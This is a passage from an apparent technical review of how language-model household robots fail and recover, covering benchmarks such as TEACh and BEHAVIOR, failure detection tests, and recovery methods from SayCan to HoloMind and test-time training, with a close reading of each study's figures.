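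Both agents got object information from the simulator, so neither log includes failures to recognise an object from a camera image. When Farag and colleagues reran the older HELPER system with this information, its success rate was 17.1%, compared with the published 12.2%. DANLI, which uses hand-coded recovery rules, did not improve. After a manual review of every failed task, *RoboAgent* (2026) attributes about 43% of the failures in ALFWorld, which also has a visual version, to object recognition.

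### Mistakes in the plan itself

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) tests planning without search or aiming. A language model receives a text description of the objects and their states, then writes the whole action sequence. A simulator runs the plan and automatically sorts any errors by type. Failing to open a box before taking something out counts as a missing step. An impossible action is one the object doesn't allow, such as grasping something the agent can't pick up.

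The results below are for 100 tasks from BEHAVIOR, which averaged 14.6 actions. Each action is a whole operation, such as grasping an apple.

| Model | Missing step | Wrong order | Impossible action | Unneeded action | Ran fully but missed the goal | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 38% | 15% | 3% | 6% | 8% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 9% | 1% | 0% | 6% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 5% | 1% | 2% | 9% | 60% |
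| o1-preview | 6% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 10% | 81% |

The rows don't add up exactly to 100%, because error types can overlap and a few plans named objects that didn't exist.

Most models failed mainly by leaving out steps. o1-preview, which reasons before answering, made far fewer of these errors, but it wrote more plans that ran without a rejected action and still missed the goal. These made up 10 of its 19 failures, compared with 6 of GPT-4o's 53. This can happen when a model misunderstands what the user wants. In a separate test of turning requests into goals, every model asked to serve a meal chose putting the chicken on the table as the goal, when the correct goal was to put it on a plate.

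These models are old, and later results are much better. *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used a new test set. The winning team's plans succeeded on 98% of BEHAVIOR tasks, compared with 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro without special preparation. *ReCAPA* (2026), which adds a method for correcting errors before they spread, reports 77%.

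The winning team used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters for BEHAVIOR, trained on plans that the official checker had verified. A model that small is unlikely to be a better general planner than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It probably learned the simulator's rules, which suggests that many of the 2024 errors came from not knowing them. Bao and colleagues make a similar point about the whole competition. People say "put the milk in the fridge" without mentioning the door or a free hand, but the simulator requires a step for each.

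VirtualHome, the competition's other simulator, has more varied requests and was harder. The winning team's plans ran without a rejected action 94.3% of the time but met the goal only 82.6% of the time, so in about two thirds of its failures, every action was accepted but the goal wasn't met. Smaller models remain much weaker on VirtualHome. In *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026), two 7-billion-parameter models succeeded on 33% and 36% of tasks, even after the paper's method improved their scores.

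### How categories and simulators shift the blame

Every valid action succeeds in the competition's simulators. A grasp can't slip and a door can't jam, so any failure must be a planning failure. Other simulators add failures that have little to do with the agent's intelligence. *RoboAgent* attributes about 17% of failures to low-level control, and suggests that the simulator may be responsible for some of them. For example, the agent might be unable to interact with an object next to it, or to specify which of two identical objects it wants.

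When the agent has to control a robot's movements, physical errors become more prominent. For *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings of a learned policy attempting 50 tasks. Failed grasps were the most common error, but the robot also often did subtasks in the wrong order.

The causes of failure also vary with the choice of tasks. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) sorts failures from many test suites and finds a "cognitive" root cause in 28 to 38% of failures in three of them, including a safety test and a painting test, but in under 8% in ten others, including tests of humanoid movement.

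Different models can also fail for different reasons in the same system, so a breakdown of one agent's failures is a poor guide to improving another. *TARSphere* (2026) labelled 2,535 failed runs with a model's help. It attributed 52.9% of Qwen3.7-Plus's failures to errors in using the software tools that connect it to the robot, and 48.9% of Qwen3.8-27B's failures to errors about the state of the task.

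When an episode contains several errors, a reviewer has to decide which one caused the failure. In one LongAct episode, the agent puts a book in the wrong place without noticing. When it later tries to pick up a second book, its record no longer matches the room, and the episode ends. A reviewer who looks at the first mistake would call this an execution error, while one who looks at the final step might blame memory or planning.

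In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), reviewers attribute a failure to the earliest error that the robot never corrected and that prevented it from finishing. This keeps them from blaming a later error that the first one caused, but the type of error can still be unclear. Under the definitions in *WorldFailBench* (2026), closing a cabinet before putting an object inside is a planning failure even if the robot closes the door perfectly. The benchmark also has an "indeterminate" category for failures whose type reviewers can't identify, for instance because something blocks the view of the decisive moment. Studies without such a category have to assign these failures to planning or execution.

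### Failures that nobody logs

A list of rejected actions can't include silent failures, where the simulator accepts an action but the result is wrong, as when an agent fills a dirty mug with coffee.

The final check in Farag and colleagues' system gives some idea of which failures are missing from the log. If the chore is still incomplete when the plan ends, the system reports the failure to the model and prompts it to identify what is missing. Among the chores that succeeded only after this check, 63% needed objects or steps that the planner had left out, such as washing kitchenware. The other 37% required the agent to repeat earlier steps, for example because an object wasn't where the agent had tried to put it. Silent failures can therefore come from planning or execution. These percentages may rest on few cases, since removing the check reduced the number of successes by only about eight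 in 181 episodes.

The 10% share for missed preconditions in TEACh therefore probably understates bad planning. LongAct's 27.7% includes silent failures, because its labels start from goals left unmet at the end, but it relies on one language model's judgement. Neither figure supports the claim that most of these agents' failures on household chores are planning failures. The share of planning failures could change as robots get better at searching for and handling objects, or as planners improve.

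### Whether models notice failures

An agent must notice a silent failure before it can recover from it. In *FAER*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by inserting failures into simulated household tasks. In a drop, a held object falls to the floor before the simulated figure puts it down. In a failed search, the figure walks to the wrong place. In a failed grasp, it reaches for an object but doesn't pick it up.

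The dataset has 3,323 such episodes, and the test set contains about 3,000 samples, split evenly between failures and normal moments just before them. A model receives the task, the actions so far and four images of the latest event. It must determine whether something unexpected happened (detection), choose the type of failure (categorisation), identify the action and object involved (description), and give the next action (correction). Each question includes the model's own earlier answers, so an early mistake can affect later answers.

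| Model | Detection accuracy | Share of failures noticed | Categorisation | Description | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 72% | 75% | 60% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 67% | 81% | 44% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 46% | 75% | 32% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62% | 40% | 67% | 36% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58% | 22% | 56% | 26% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 51% | 93% | 34% | 3% | 36% |
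| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50% | 0.2% | 50% | 11% | 50% |

Always giving the same answer would score about 50% on detection. Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never flagged a failure, while Llama 3.2 usually did. Most of the other models missed more failures than they caught. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

GPT-4o detected 72% of failures but also raised false alarms in 31% of normal samples. False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real chore than in a balanced test, because most subgoals in a real chore succeed. If 19.5% of subgoals failed, as in TEACh, GPT-4o would correctly flag about 14 failures in every 100 subgoals and wrongly flag about 25 successes. Nearly two thirds of its alarms would be false, and an agent that acted on each one would waste time trying to fix subgoals that had succeeded.

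Failed grasps were the hardest to detect. GPT-4o's accuracy on them was 61%, compared with 74% for drops and 76% for failed searches. A dropped object ends up on the floor, but a failed grasp leaves the room unchanged, so the only visual evidence may be an empty hand. Better vision might not be enough. Qwen2.5-72B received a written description of the room instead of images, and its accuracy was 90% on failed searches but only 49% on failed grasps.

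When Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o the right answers to the earlier questions about what had happened, its correction score rose to 99.7%, and it did just as well without images. The score was this high partly because the inserted failures have obvious remedies, such as picking up the cereal that fell. The test requires only the next action, so it doesn't measure recoveries that take several steps in the right order, such as emptying a full sink with a mug in one hand.

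## Trials of repairing a failed step during execution

Some of the first robots to plan with language models had no direct way to tell the planner that a step had failed. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, described one of them, SayCan, which Google ran on a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up an apple. Before each step, the language model estimated how useful each skill would be for the request, and a separately trained value function used the camera image to estimate whether the skill would work. The robot then chose the skill with the highest product:

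score = P(skill is useful for the request) × P(skill succeeds from here)

If no apple is in view, SayCan's value function gives "pick up the apple" a low score, so the robot looks for one first. On 11 requests that tested whether plans fitted the current state of the kitchen, the value functions raised the number of correct plans from two to seven. On 15 long requests, SayCan planned 11 correctly and carried out seven.

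This design prevents some failures but is poor at repairing those that occur. SayCan adds each chosen skill to the language model's record whether or not the skill worked, so after a failed attempt to grasp an apple, the record still lists the apple as picked up. Ahn and colleagues acknowledged this limitation.

### Feedback in the prompt

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added feedback to the prompt after each skill, stating whether the skill had succeeded and, in some versions, which objects were present. In 120 trials in a real kitchen, SayCan, which lacked this feedback, completed 30.8% of requests. Success reports raised this to 48.7%, and adding object descriptions raised it to 60.4%.

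Much of the gain came from trials in which a person deliberately made a skill fail. In those trials, SayCan completed 0% to 12.5% of requests, depending on the type of task, while the version with both kinds of feedback completed 33% to 75%. Without interference, SayCan completed 50% to 83% and the version with feedback completed 75% to 100%. The overall figures therefore depend on how often the experimenters interfered. A person also supplied the object descriptions, so only the 48.7% figure comes from automatic feedback.

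A trained image classifier produced the success reports. If it reported a failure that hadn't happened, the robot repeated a finished step, and if it missed a real failure, the planner continued with incorrect information about the kitchen.

Knowing whether the last action worked isn't always enough. In a simulated version with coloured blocks, the robot could knock over a tower it had partly built, undoing earlier successes. It stacked all the blocks 10% of the time when told whether its last action had worked, and 26% of the time when given a running description of which parts of the goal were complete.

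### Hand-written repairs in TEACh

*DANLI* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) added error recovery to TEACh using a symbolic planner, which searches for a sequence of actions using explicit rules about what each action requires and changes. If the agent needs a mug but hasn't seen one, it adds an imaginary mug to its records, marks it as unobserved and plans a search for it. When an action fails, a hand-written decision tree selects the response. If the sink is full, for example, the agent clears it out first. If repeated repairs fail, the agent abandons the subgoal and moves to the next one.

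DANLI's main test was Execution from Dialogue History, in which the agent takes over a partly finished TEACh session. Disabling replanning lowered the agent's success rate from 17.3% to 14.9% in unfamiliar rooms and from 16.9% to 14.9% in familiar ones. Replanning resolved about half of the failures in which the agent's map no longer matched the room. But when an attempt to handle an object had no effect and replanning didn't help, the remaining rules resolved only about 12% of cases.

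HELPER, Sarch and colleagues' system, also has hand-coded preconditions, but a language model writes its repairs. After a failure, an image-matching model compares the camera view with a list of descriptions of possible problems, such as an object blocking the way. HELPER then retrieves similar past failures and their solutions from memory, and GPT-4 uses them to write a short corrective program, which can include moves like stepping back or finding another viewpoint.

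Image-based correction added little. HELPER completed 84 of the 612 Trajectory from Dialogue episodes in unfamiliar rooms with it, and 79 without it. Removing the coded precondition checks reduced the total by 13, and replacing the retrieved examples with a fixed prompt reduced it by 15. Preventing a failure with a simple rule may therefore have helped more than diagnosing it afterwards, though differences this small are weak evidence. Perception mattered far more, as HELPER completed 138 episodes when the simulator supplied exact distances and object outlines.

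### One full sink, four prompts

Farag and colleagues at Toshiba replaced the coded preconditions with questions to a language model. Their method, Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery, has three stages that run when a subgoal fails and a fourth that runs after the plan ends. The prompts include the task, the plan, and a record of the relevant objects and what the agent is holding, but no worked examples.

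One sample record in the paper shows an agent making coffee. The agent is holding a dirty mug, and the sink contains a cup, two wine bottles, a fork and a spoon. If the agent tried to put the mug in the sink and the simulator rejected the action, changing position wouldn't help.

The first prompt asks whether the failed step is important for the task, and why. Here the answer should be yes, because the task requires coffee in a clean mug. If the mug were already clean, the agent could skip washing it.

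Next, the model must decide whether the agent needs to do something else first. A good answer is to put the mug on the counter, empty the sink and pick the mug up again. The agent carries out these steps and retries the placement.

If the model decides that nothing is missing, the third prompt states that the action is impossible and asks for a workaround. One workaround is to fetch a clean mug from a cupboard, since the task doesn't require a particular mug.

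If the chore is still unfinished when the plan ends, the fourth prompt is used to find out what remains to be done. By then the mug may be full of coffee and still dirty, so the agent might have to pour the coffee out, clear the sink, wash the mug and fill it again.

### Results from the same starting plans

The strongest part of the study is its comparison with a version of the agent that has no error recovery. Both versions started from the same GPT-4o plans and used the same executor. Farag and colleagues ran them on 181 episodes in rooms that appear in the training data and 612 in new rooms. The episode counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

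| Recovery method | Familiar rooms (181) | Unfamiliar rooms (612) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (24.9%) | 135 (22.1%) |
| Plain chain of thought, GPT-4o | 56 (30.9%) | 168 (27.5%) |
| Four stages, Llama-3.1-8B | 52 (28.7%) | 148 (24.2%) |
| Four stages, Qwen2.5-7B | 52 (28.7%) | 151 (24.7%) |
| Four stages, o3-mini | 64 (35.4%) | 183 (29.9%) |
| Four stages, GPT-4o | 66 (36.5%) | 191 (31.2%) |

With GPT-4o, recovery added 21 completed chores in familiar rooms and 56 in unfamiliar ones. If recovery made no difference, gaps this large would arise about 2% of the time in familiar rooms and less than 0.1% of the time in unfamiliar ones. Goal-condition success in familiar rooms rose by a similar amount, from 39.3% to 50.1%, so recovery mostly turned failures into complete successes and did little to bring the remaining failures closer to completion.

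The evidence for using four separate stages is weaker. In the chain-of-thought version, GPT-4o received the same information but reasoned about each failure in a single prompt. This version produced more than half of the gain in both sets of rooms. The four-stage version completed 33 more of the 793 episodes, which could plausibly be due to chance. The description of the chain-of-thought version also mentions only recovery from "the current failure", so that version may not have included a second attempt after the plan ended. Without that final stage, the four-stage version completed 58 chores in familiar rooms, two more than the chain-of-thought version.

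The two small models gained much less than GPT-4o, although they used the same GPT-4o plans. Qwen2.5-7B seldom tried to repair failed subgoals because it classified most of them as unimportant.

### Removing one stage at a time

Farag and colleagues also removed parts of the GPT-4o system and reran it in the familiar rooms.

| Version | Chores completed (of 181) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 66 | – |
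| Without the importance stage | 61 | −5 |
| Without the precondition stage | 58 | −8 |
| Without the workaround stage | 64 | −2 |
| Without the final stage | 58 | −8 |
| Without the precondition and final stages | 47 | −19 |
| Without object search | 57 | −9 |
| With three to five worked examples per stage | 69 | +3 |

The precondition and final stages account for most of the benefit. With both removed, the system completed only two more chores than it did with no recovery. Farag and colleagues conclude that the two stages deal with different problems. The results are broadly consistent with this, since removing both reduced the number of completed chores by 19, close to the 16 expected from adding the separate losses. The small excess could mean that either stage alone is enough to save a few of the chores, or it could be noise.

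A loss of two chores is too small to show that the workaround stage has any effect. The losses of eight would be convincing if removing a stage never turned a failure into a success, but this can't be checked because the paper gives only totals.

Object search is a separate component that uses locations mentioned in the dialogue. Missing objects caused 26% of failed games without it and 17% with it. The paper says that the chain-of-thought version used the same object search, but doesn't make clear whether the version without recovery did. If it didn't, some of the 21-chore gain in familiar rooms came from object search.

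The workaround stage may have looked worse in TEACh than it would in a home. About half of the subgoals that reached this stage involved an object the agent couldn't find, and the model often suggested a substitute. In one case it proposed putting remote controls on a sofa because the agent hadn't seen a chair. TEACh counts that as a failure, though some users would accept it. Other suggestions, such as using apples instead of lettuce in a salad, would probably be less welcome.

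### Why success rose when most repairs failed

Only 14% of the subgoals handled by the precondition stage went on to succeed. The published rates make it possible to follow 1,000 planned subgoals through the system:

| Point in the process | Subgoals |
|---|---|
| In the initial plans | 1,000 |
| Failed | 195 |
| Failed and judged important | 129 |
| Given extra steps by the precondition stage | 120 |
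| Succeeded after those steps | 17 |
| Sent to the workaround stage instead | 9 |

GPT-4o flagged a missing precondition for 93% of the subgoals that reached this stage. Problems such as a full hand or a missing knife caused only about a tenth of execution failures, so many of these flags may instead have been suggestions to search for an object again.

A subgoal moves to the workaround stage only when the model finds no missing precondition, so if the agent can't reach a knife, a needless extra step can keep the model from suggesting a different one. Only about nine in every 1,000 subgoals reached the workaround stage, which helps explain why removing that stage had so little effect.

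Farag and colleagues examined 30 subgoals that still failed after the extra steps. In four, the model had missed the real precondition, for example by not recognising that a full container needed emptying. In 16, the agent couldn't find the object. In the other ten, the model proposed the right steps but the agent couldn't carry them out, perhaps because it stood in the wrong place or something blocked its way. The sample is small, but it suggests better reasoning about preconditions would fix only a minority of these failures. When object handling failed and replanning couldn't fix it, DANLI's hand-written rules did about as poorly as the model.

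A 14% repair rate is still compatible with the rise in completed chores. Without recovery, 136 of the 181 chores in familiar rooms failed. The full system completed a net 21 more chores, equal to 15% of those failures. If the average plan had 12 subgoals, the precondition stage would have repaired about 36 subgoals across all the episodes. Without that stage, the system completed eight fewer chores, so only about one in five repairs would need to have made the difference between failure and success.

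Repairs can have an even larger effect on chores when failed subgoals are clustered in a few of them. Suppose ten chores cannot be completed because an object is missing, and each has eight failed subgoals, while 20 other chores have one failure each. Repairing 14 of the isolated failures would fix 14% of the failed subgoals but rescue 14 of the 30 chores. A successful repair can also prevent later failures. The importance stage helps without repairing anything, partly by keeping a few episodes below the failed-action limit.

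### Who knows that the chore has failed?

The final stage runs only if the chore is unsuccessful, and its prompt includes that fact. Farag and colleagues don't say where the information comes from. It most likely comes from the simulator, which can check whether the room meets TEACh's goal conditions. A robot in a home has no such check, so it might finish its plan with a dirty mug of coffee still on the counter, and nothing would prompt it to look again.

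The result without the final stage is therefore a better guide to what the robot could do alone. In that result, the robot completed 58 of the 181 chores (32.0%), compared with 45 without recovery. This still suggests that recovery during execution helps, but the gain falls from 21 chores to 13. The paper doesn't give this result for unfamiliar rooms.

Running the final stage after every chore would avoid the need for a signal, but the prompt would then wrongly describe finished chores as failures. The model might then order the agent to wash a mug that already held good coffee. If this spoiled eight of the 58 successes, it would cancel the stage's benefit. A neutral prompt asking whether the chore was finished would be safer, but its value would depend on how reliably the model could judge the state of the room.

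An agent can also ask the user. When HELPER judges that it has finished, it asks whether the task is complete and whether it missed anything. In unfamiliar rooms, one round of feedback raised the number of completed episodes from 84 to 100 of 612, and a second raised it to 107. The answers tell the agent which steps it missed, not just whether the task succeeded, but someone has to inspect the work to provide them.

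*ReflexGrad* (2025) instead scores progress at each step during the task, and several low scores in a row trigger a slower process that diagnoses the problem and writes a new plan. In one ALFWorld example, an agent has to heat a tomato and put it in a cabinet. It tries the stove, but ALFWorld accepts only the microwave for heating. After scores of 2, 2, 1 and 1, the system identifies the mistake, and the agent finishes the task at step 11.

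This approach suits an agent that is obviously stuck. It is less likely to help with silent failures, because an agent could receive high scores throughout a task and still end up with coffee in a dirty mug.

### Comparisons with other systems

Farag and colleagues report beating the strongest earlier system, HELPER, by 19 percentage points. HELPER completed 31 of 181 episodes in their rerun with perfect object information, and their own agent completed 66. Their agent completed 45 without any recovery, so recovery does not account for 14 of the 35 episodes in its lead. The planner, the executor and the initial tour of the room could all have contributed, and Farag and colleagues advise caution about the comparison because the executors differ.

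HELPER also did much better in the HELPER paper's own test with perfect perception, where it completed 185 of 612 episodes (30.2%) in unfamiliar rooms, six fewer than the Toshiba agent. HELPER had easier conditions there, including being given the true reason for each failed action and being allowed 50 failures instead of 30. The Toshiba agent had a different advantage in its final stage. The Toshiba agent was also much more efficient, with a path-weighted score of 20.0% versus HELPER's 9.1%. A system's rank on TEACh can therefore depend heavily on details that have little to do with how it repairs errors.

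Perfect object information also makes recovery easier. The language model receives a correct record of which mug is dirty and what the sink contains. With a camera, the agent might record the mug as clean, and the importance stage could then skip washing it. HELPER's large gain from exact distances and outlines suggests that the Toshiba agent would fail many of the tasks it now completes if it had to recognise objects itself, though how much recovery would still help is unknown.

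A more useful test would put HELPER's coded precondition checks into the Toshiba executor and compare them with the language model's output. Farag and colleagues argue that their approach needs less specialist knowledge and should adapt more easily, but they tested it in only one simulator. For a rule as simple as needing an empty hand to pick something up, code takes less compute and is more reliable, but the language model should do better on problems nobody foresaw.

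### Later tests

Nobody seems to have published a newer, directly comparable result on Trajectory from Dialogue. *HELPER-X* (Sarch, Somani and colleagues, 2024), a successor to HELPER, expanded the memory and let the agent ask questions, but its main aim was to make one agent work across TEACh and three other benchmarks. More recent work on recovery often uses other tasks. For example, *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) built new chores in the BEHAVIOR simulator, including packing objects into tight containers, where a bad early choice can leave no room for the last item. The agent must get every required object into place within a fixed number of actions.

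*Functional Cache Grafting* uses TEACh, with its own changing tasks. When a plan, written as code, produces an error, the system rewrites only the faulty part, such as a wrong name for a drawer, and keeps the code before and after it. In a test on simulated robot-arm tasks, rewriting the whole program instead lowered the success rate from 45.9% to 35.8% and increased code-writing time from 3.2 to 6.9 seconds. A full rewrite can introduce new mistakes into steps that were already correct. The Toshiba method also avoids much of that risk, because it adds or replaces a few subgoals and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged.

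## Trials of critics, memory and training on failures

Farag and colleagues' four-stage method repairs one failed subgoal at a time and does not use past failures to improve on later tasks. Other researchers have added a critic that can pass a failure up to a higher-level planner, given the agent a memory of earlier failures, or trained the model on such failures.

### A missing apple in HoloMind

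HoloMind, the agent that Zhu and colleagues built for LongAct's nine-goal requests, has two planners. The upper planner turns the request into a graph of goals, with an arrow wherever one goal must come before another. If the user wants a sliced apple on a plate and the lamp switched on, the agent has to slice the apple before serving it, but it can switch on the lamp whenever it is nearby. Before passing a goal to the lower planner, the upper planner rewrites it using what the agent has learned so far, so that the lower planner can act on it without knowing the rest of the request.

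The lower planner lists the objects the goal involves and looks them up in the spatial memory, a 3D map of the house with pictures of each object from several angles. A program that matches images to text picks out the most likely entries. A vision-language model then checks their pictures against the description, for example to tell several mugs apart. If the memory has no match, the lower planner adds subgoals to search for the object or open containers where it might be. The executor turns each subgoal into calls to ready-made functions for moving and handling objects.

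A separate episodic memory records the agent's location, what it is holding and which subgoals it has finished. The memory also collects general rules, for example that the agent can hold only one object at a time.

The critic monitors both planners and the executor. At each step it gives one of three orders:

- **Pass:** carry on with the plan.
- **Refine:** make a local adjustment, such as looking from a different angle.
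- **Replan:** send the problem back to a planner.

In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an agent told to pick up the apple on the table can't see one. The critic first has the executor turn and look again. If the apple still doesn't appear, the critic sends the problem to the upper planner, which reconsiders the task. It could then put off slicing and serving, switch on the lamp in the meantime, and have the lower planner search the fridge.

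The critic also stores failures with their fixes. In one episode, the agent fails to slice bread because the bread isn't resting on a surface. The critic identifies the cause, recommends putting the bread down, and records the solution. If the same problem recurs, the critic can apply the stored fix without further trial and error.

### Removing and upgrading parts of HoloMind

Zhu and colleagues removed one part at a time from a version of HoloMind that used Qwen3-VL-32B throughout.

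| Version | Goal-condition success | Full success | Navigation steps | Object interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51.2% | 15.0% | 1,692 | 28.7 |
| Without the upper planner | 32.6% | 12.2% | 1,435 | 24.5 |
| Without episodic memory | 51.3% | 17.7% | 2,221 | 36.3 |
| Without the critic | 29.2% | 6.5% | 2,018 | 222 |

Removing the critic reduced performance the most. The agent met far fewer goal conditions, so most of its extra object interactions achieved nothing. This is consistent with an agent repeating an action that can't work, as one without the bread diagnosis might keep trying to slice. The critic detects failures, requests new viewpoints, triggers replanning and stores fixes. The experiment removed all these functions together, so it can't show which one matters most.

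Without episodic memory, the agent met as many conditions as before but took about 30% more navigation steps. Episodic memory seems to prevent wasted trips without making success more likely. However, the agent still had its spatial memory, which records where things are, and the critic may have kept its own store of fixes. Zhu and colleagues did not test a version without the spatial memory.

The full-success figures are less reliable. Most of them are consistent with 107 episodes per version, which would mean about 16 completed chores for the full system, 7 without the critic and 19 without episodic memory. A difference of three chores could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that episodic memory makes full success less likely.

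In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-8B in every module and upgraded one module at a time to the 32B model.

| Upgraded module | Goal-condition success | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | – |
| Upper planner | 26.3% | 1.8 |
| Executor | 27.1% | 2.6 |
| Critic | 28.5% | 4.0 |
| Lower planner | 42.8% | 18.3 |
| All modules | 51.2% | 26.7 |

Upgrading the lower planner alone gives about two thirds of the gain from upgrading all modules. This planner has to find the right objects and put the subgoals in a workable order, and earlier language models often left out steps in that kind of plan. The four separate gains add up to 26.7, the same as the gain from upgrading all modules together, so the gain from improving one module doesn't seem to depend on improving the others.

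Removing the critic lowered the score by 22 points, while running the critic on a stronger model raised it by only four. Having a critic may therefore matter more than how capable the critic is. However, the two experiments started from different systems, and nobody removed the critic from the 8B version.

Zhu and colleagues also measured whether agents score faster as an episode goes on. Their improvement rate divides the episode into equal segments and measures whether the score rises more steeply in the later ones. The rate was 1.64 for the full system, 1.11 without episodic memory, 0.16 without the critic and −0.32 for the same model working alone. They interpret a high rate as learning from experience. But an agent that explored the house in the first half of an episode and moved objects in the second would also get a high rate, even if it had learned nothing from its mistakes.

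The critic can also miss an error until it is too late to correct, as in the LongAct episode with the misplaced book. HoloMind does much worse on a version of LongAct with shorter, vaguer requests. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to HoloMind revising plans only after a failure instead of looking for the missing information first.

### Changing the model during the chore

HoloMind stores its lessons as text and leaves the underlying model unchanged. *Learning from Trials and Errors* introduces Reflective Test-Time Planning, which also changes the model's parameters while the agent is working. The method uses three copies of one 7-billion-parameter model. One proposes actions, another evaluates them before the agent acts, and the third evaluates them afterwards.

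Before each action, the first copy proposes several candidates. The second writes a comment on each and scores it from 0 to 100, and the agent carries out the candidate with the highest score. The third copy then receives the simulator's report of whether the action succeeded, compares the scene before and after the action, and writes its own comment and score.

An action can succeed and still turn out to be a mistake. For example, a small toy fits in the largest compartment of a cupboard, but putting it there may leave no room for a bigger object. The third copy therefore rescores earlier actions in light of what has happened since. It does this every five steps, when the agent leaves a room, or after repeated failures.

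These revised scores drive the training. The second copy learns to predict the revised comments, so that it will recognise a similar mistake before the agent makes it. For the first copy, the method converts each revised score s into a reward between −1 and 1:

reward = 2s/100 − 1

If the toy's placement scored 85 at first and 20 in hindsight, the reward would fall from 0.7 to −0.6, and training would make the model less likely to choose that placement again. Half of the second copy's training examples are its own current predictions about actions the agent hasn't tried, which are included to preserve its earlier learning. The third copy stays unchanged throughout.

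### Results on household chores

The household test uses four types of chore in the BEHAVIOR simulator. Fitting chores require packing objects into tight spaces, and selection chores require finding the most suitable item. Preparation chores have steps that must happen in a certain order, and hybrid chores combine these difficulties. Each chore covers three to seven rooms. The agent has 30 actions per chore, each a high-level command such as "go to the kitchen", so a chore involves a few dozen decisions at most.

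The table compares versions of the method with three alternatives. Reflexion adds written criticism of past actions to the prompt, and Self-Refine lets the model revise an action up to three times before carrying it out. Both ran on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The third alternative, GPT-5, used none of these techniques.

| Agent | Fitting | Selection | Preparation | Hybrid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
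| Reflexion | 8.5% | 8.8% | 15.9% | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| Self-Refine | 10.6% | 11.8% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 23.5% | 17.4% | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| Same model, no reflection | 0% | 17.6% | 11.1% | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| Evaluation before acting only | 6.4% | 11.8% | 19.0% | 12.9% | 12.5% |
| Evaluation and training after acting only | 33.5% | 5.9% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 11.5% |
| Full method | 44.7% | 32.4% | 31.7% | 25.8% | 33.7% |

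The fairest comparison is with the same model without reflection, because both had the same initial training. The full method more than triples that version's success rate. The comparison with GPT-5 is less informative because only the reflective agent had trained on similar chores. GPT-5 might also have improved with the same feedback.

Reflecting only after acting made some results worse. The percentages are consistent with a total of 128 chores outside the fitting category. The agent completed about five of these when it reflected only after acting, compared with about 17 when it didn't reflect at all. The researchers' explanation is that an agent that doesn't screen its actions beforehand learns from poor choices, which reveal little about what would have worked. Packing was an exception, perhaps because even a failed attempt shows that an object doesn't fit.

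Training the evaluator mattered more than training the model that proposes actions. Average success fell to 12.2% when the researchers stopped updating the evaluator, and to 22.2% when they stopped updating the action model instead. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from better choices among candidate actions.

Waiting for hindsight before training also helped. When the agent instead trained on its immediate evaluation after every action, its success rate was only 15.6% and it used about four times as much compute. An immediate evaluation would reward putting the toy in the large compartment.

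The full method also did better than a lookahead version that searched a tree of possible actions up to three steps ahead, which succeeded on 15.4% of chores at five to eight times the cost. Lookahead had helped much more in the experiments by Wang, Wu and colleagues, but their agent knew exactly where each link led. In a packing task, the agent must guess whether an object will fit, and the search builds on those guesses.

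### Cost and stability

The full method takes about three times as long per step as the same model without reflection. Allowing the model without reflection three times as many actions didn't raise its success rate, which was 8.5% with the higher limit and 8.8% with the normal one, so running out of steps was not its main problem. Processing several evaluations at once, simplifying the updates and using more processors cut the full method's running time by more than half, while its success rate fell only to 31.5%.

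The results depend heavily on the initial training. GPT-5 wrote example solutions for this stage, and the researchers kept only those that worked as described in the simulator. They tried fifteen combinations of data size and training length. The best gave the main result, a success rate of about 34%, and the next best gave 25%. With three times as much data and longer training, success fell to 7.5%, apparently because the model had fit the examples too closely to adapt. If the researchers chose the best combination by its results on the test chores, the 34% is probably somewhat too high.

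Training during a task can also damage the model. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to fit objects into a cupboard. With small updates to the model, the arm found a fitting place for 60% of the objects. With the largest updates, this fell to 35%, below the 53% reported without adaptation, because the model had begun to give the same answer whatever was in front of it. Each round of training used only 10 to 15 past actions, which is very little data for a large change.

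Giving the agent more time also stopped helping after a point. In the cupboard test, the share of objects that fitted rose from 51.5% to 60.0% when the limit increased from 30 steps to 50, then fell to 59.4% at 100. The small drop may be noise, but nothing in these results suggests that the agent would have done better with a longer episode.

The method also helped in two less familiar settings. In simulated homes built from scans of real buildings, the agent completed about eight of 41 preparation chores, compared with three for the best alternative. On a physical robot arm, without extra training on it, reflection raised the share of objects that fitted where they were placed from 13.1% to 40.6%. But only 13.4% ended up in the correct compartment, so many objects fitted in the wrong one.

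### HomieBot: a failed step and its replacement

HomieBot, which Li and colleagues built for EMMOE's 100 household tasks, does its learning before a task begins. At each step, its planner receives four camera images, the request, the object in the robot's hand, the history of subtasks and a report on the latest one. If that subtask failed, the report includes the reason, such as the robot's hand being full or the robot standing too far away. The planner then chooses one subtask to do next.

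Li and colleagues recorded demonstrations by controlling the robot themselves, and deliberately included some failures followed by corrections. They first trained the planner to imitate only the successful subtasks. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

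In an invented example of a pair made from a failure, the robot has opened the fridge and now needs a banana from across the kitchen.

| Part of the pair | Content |
|---|---|
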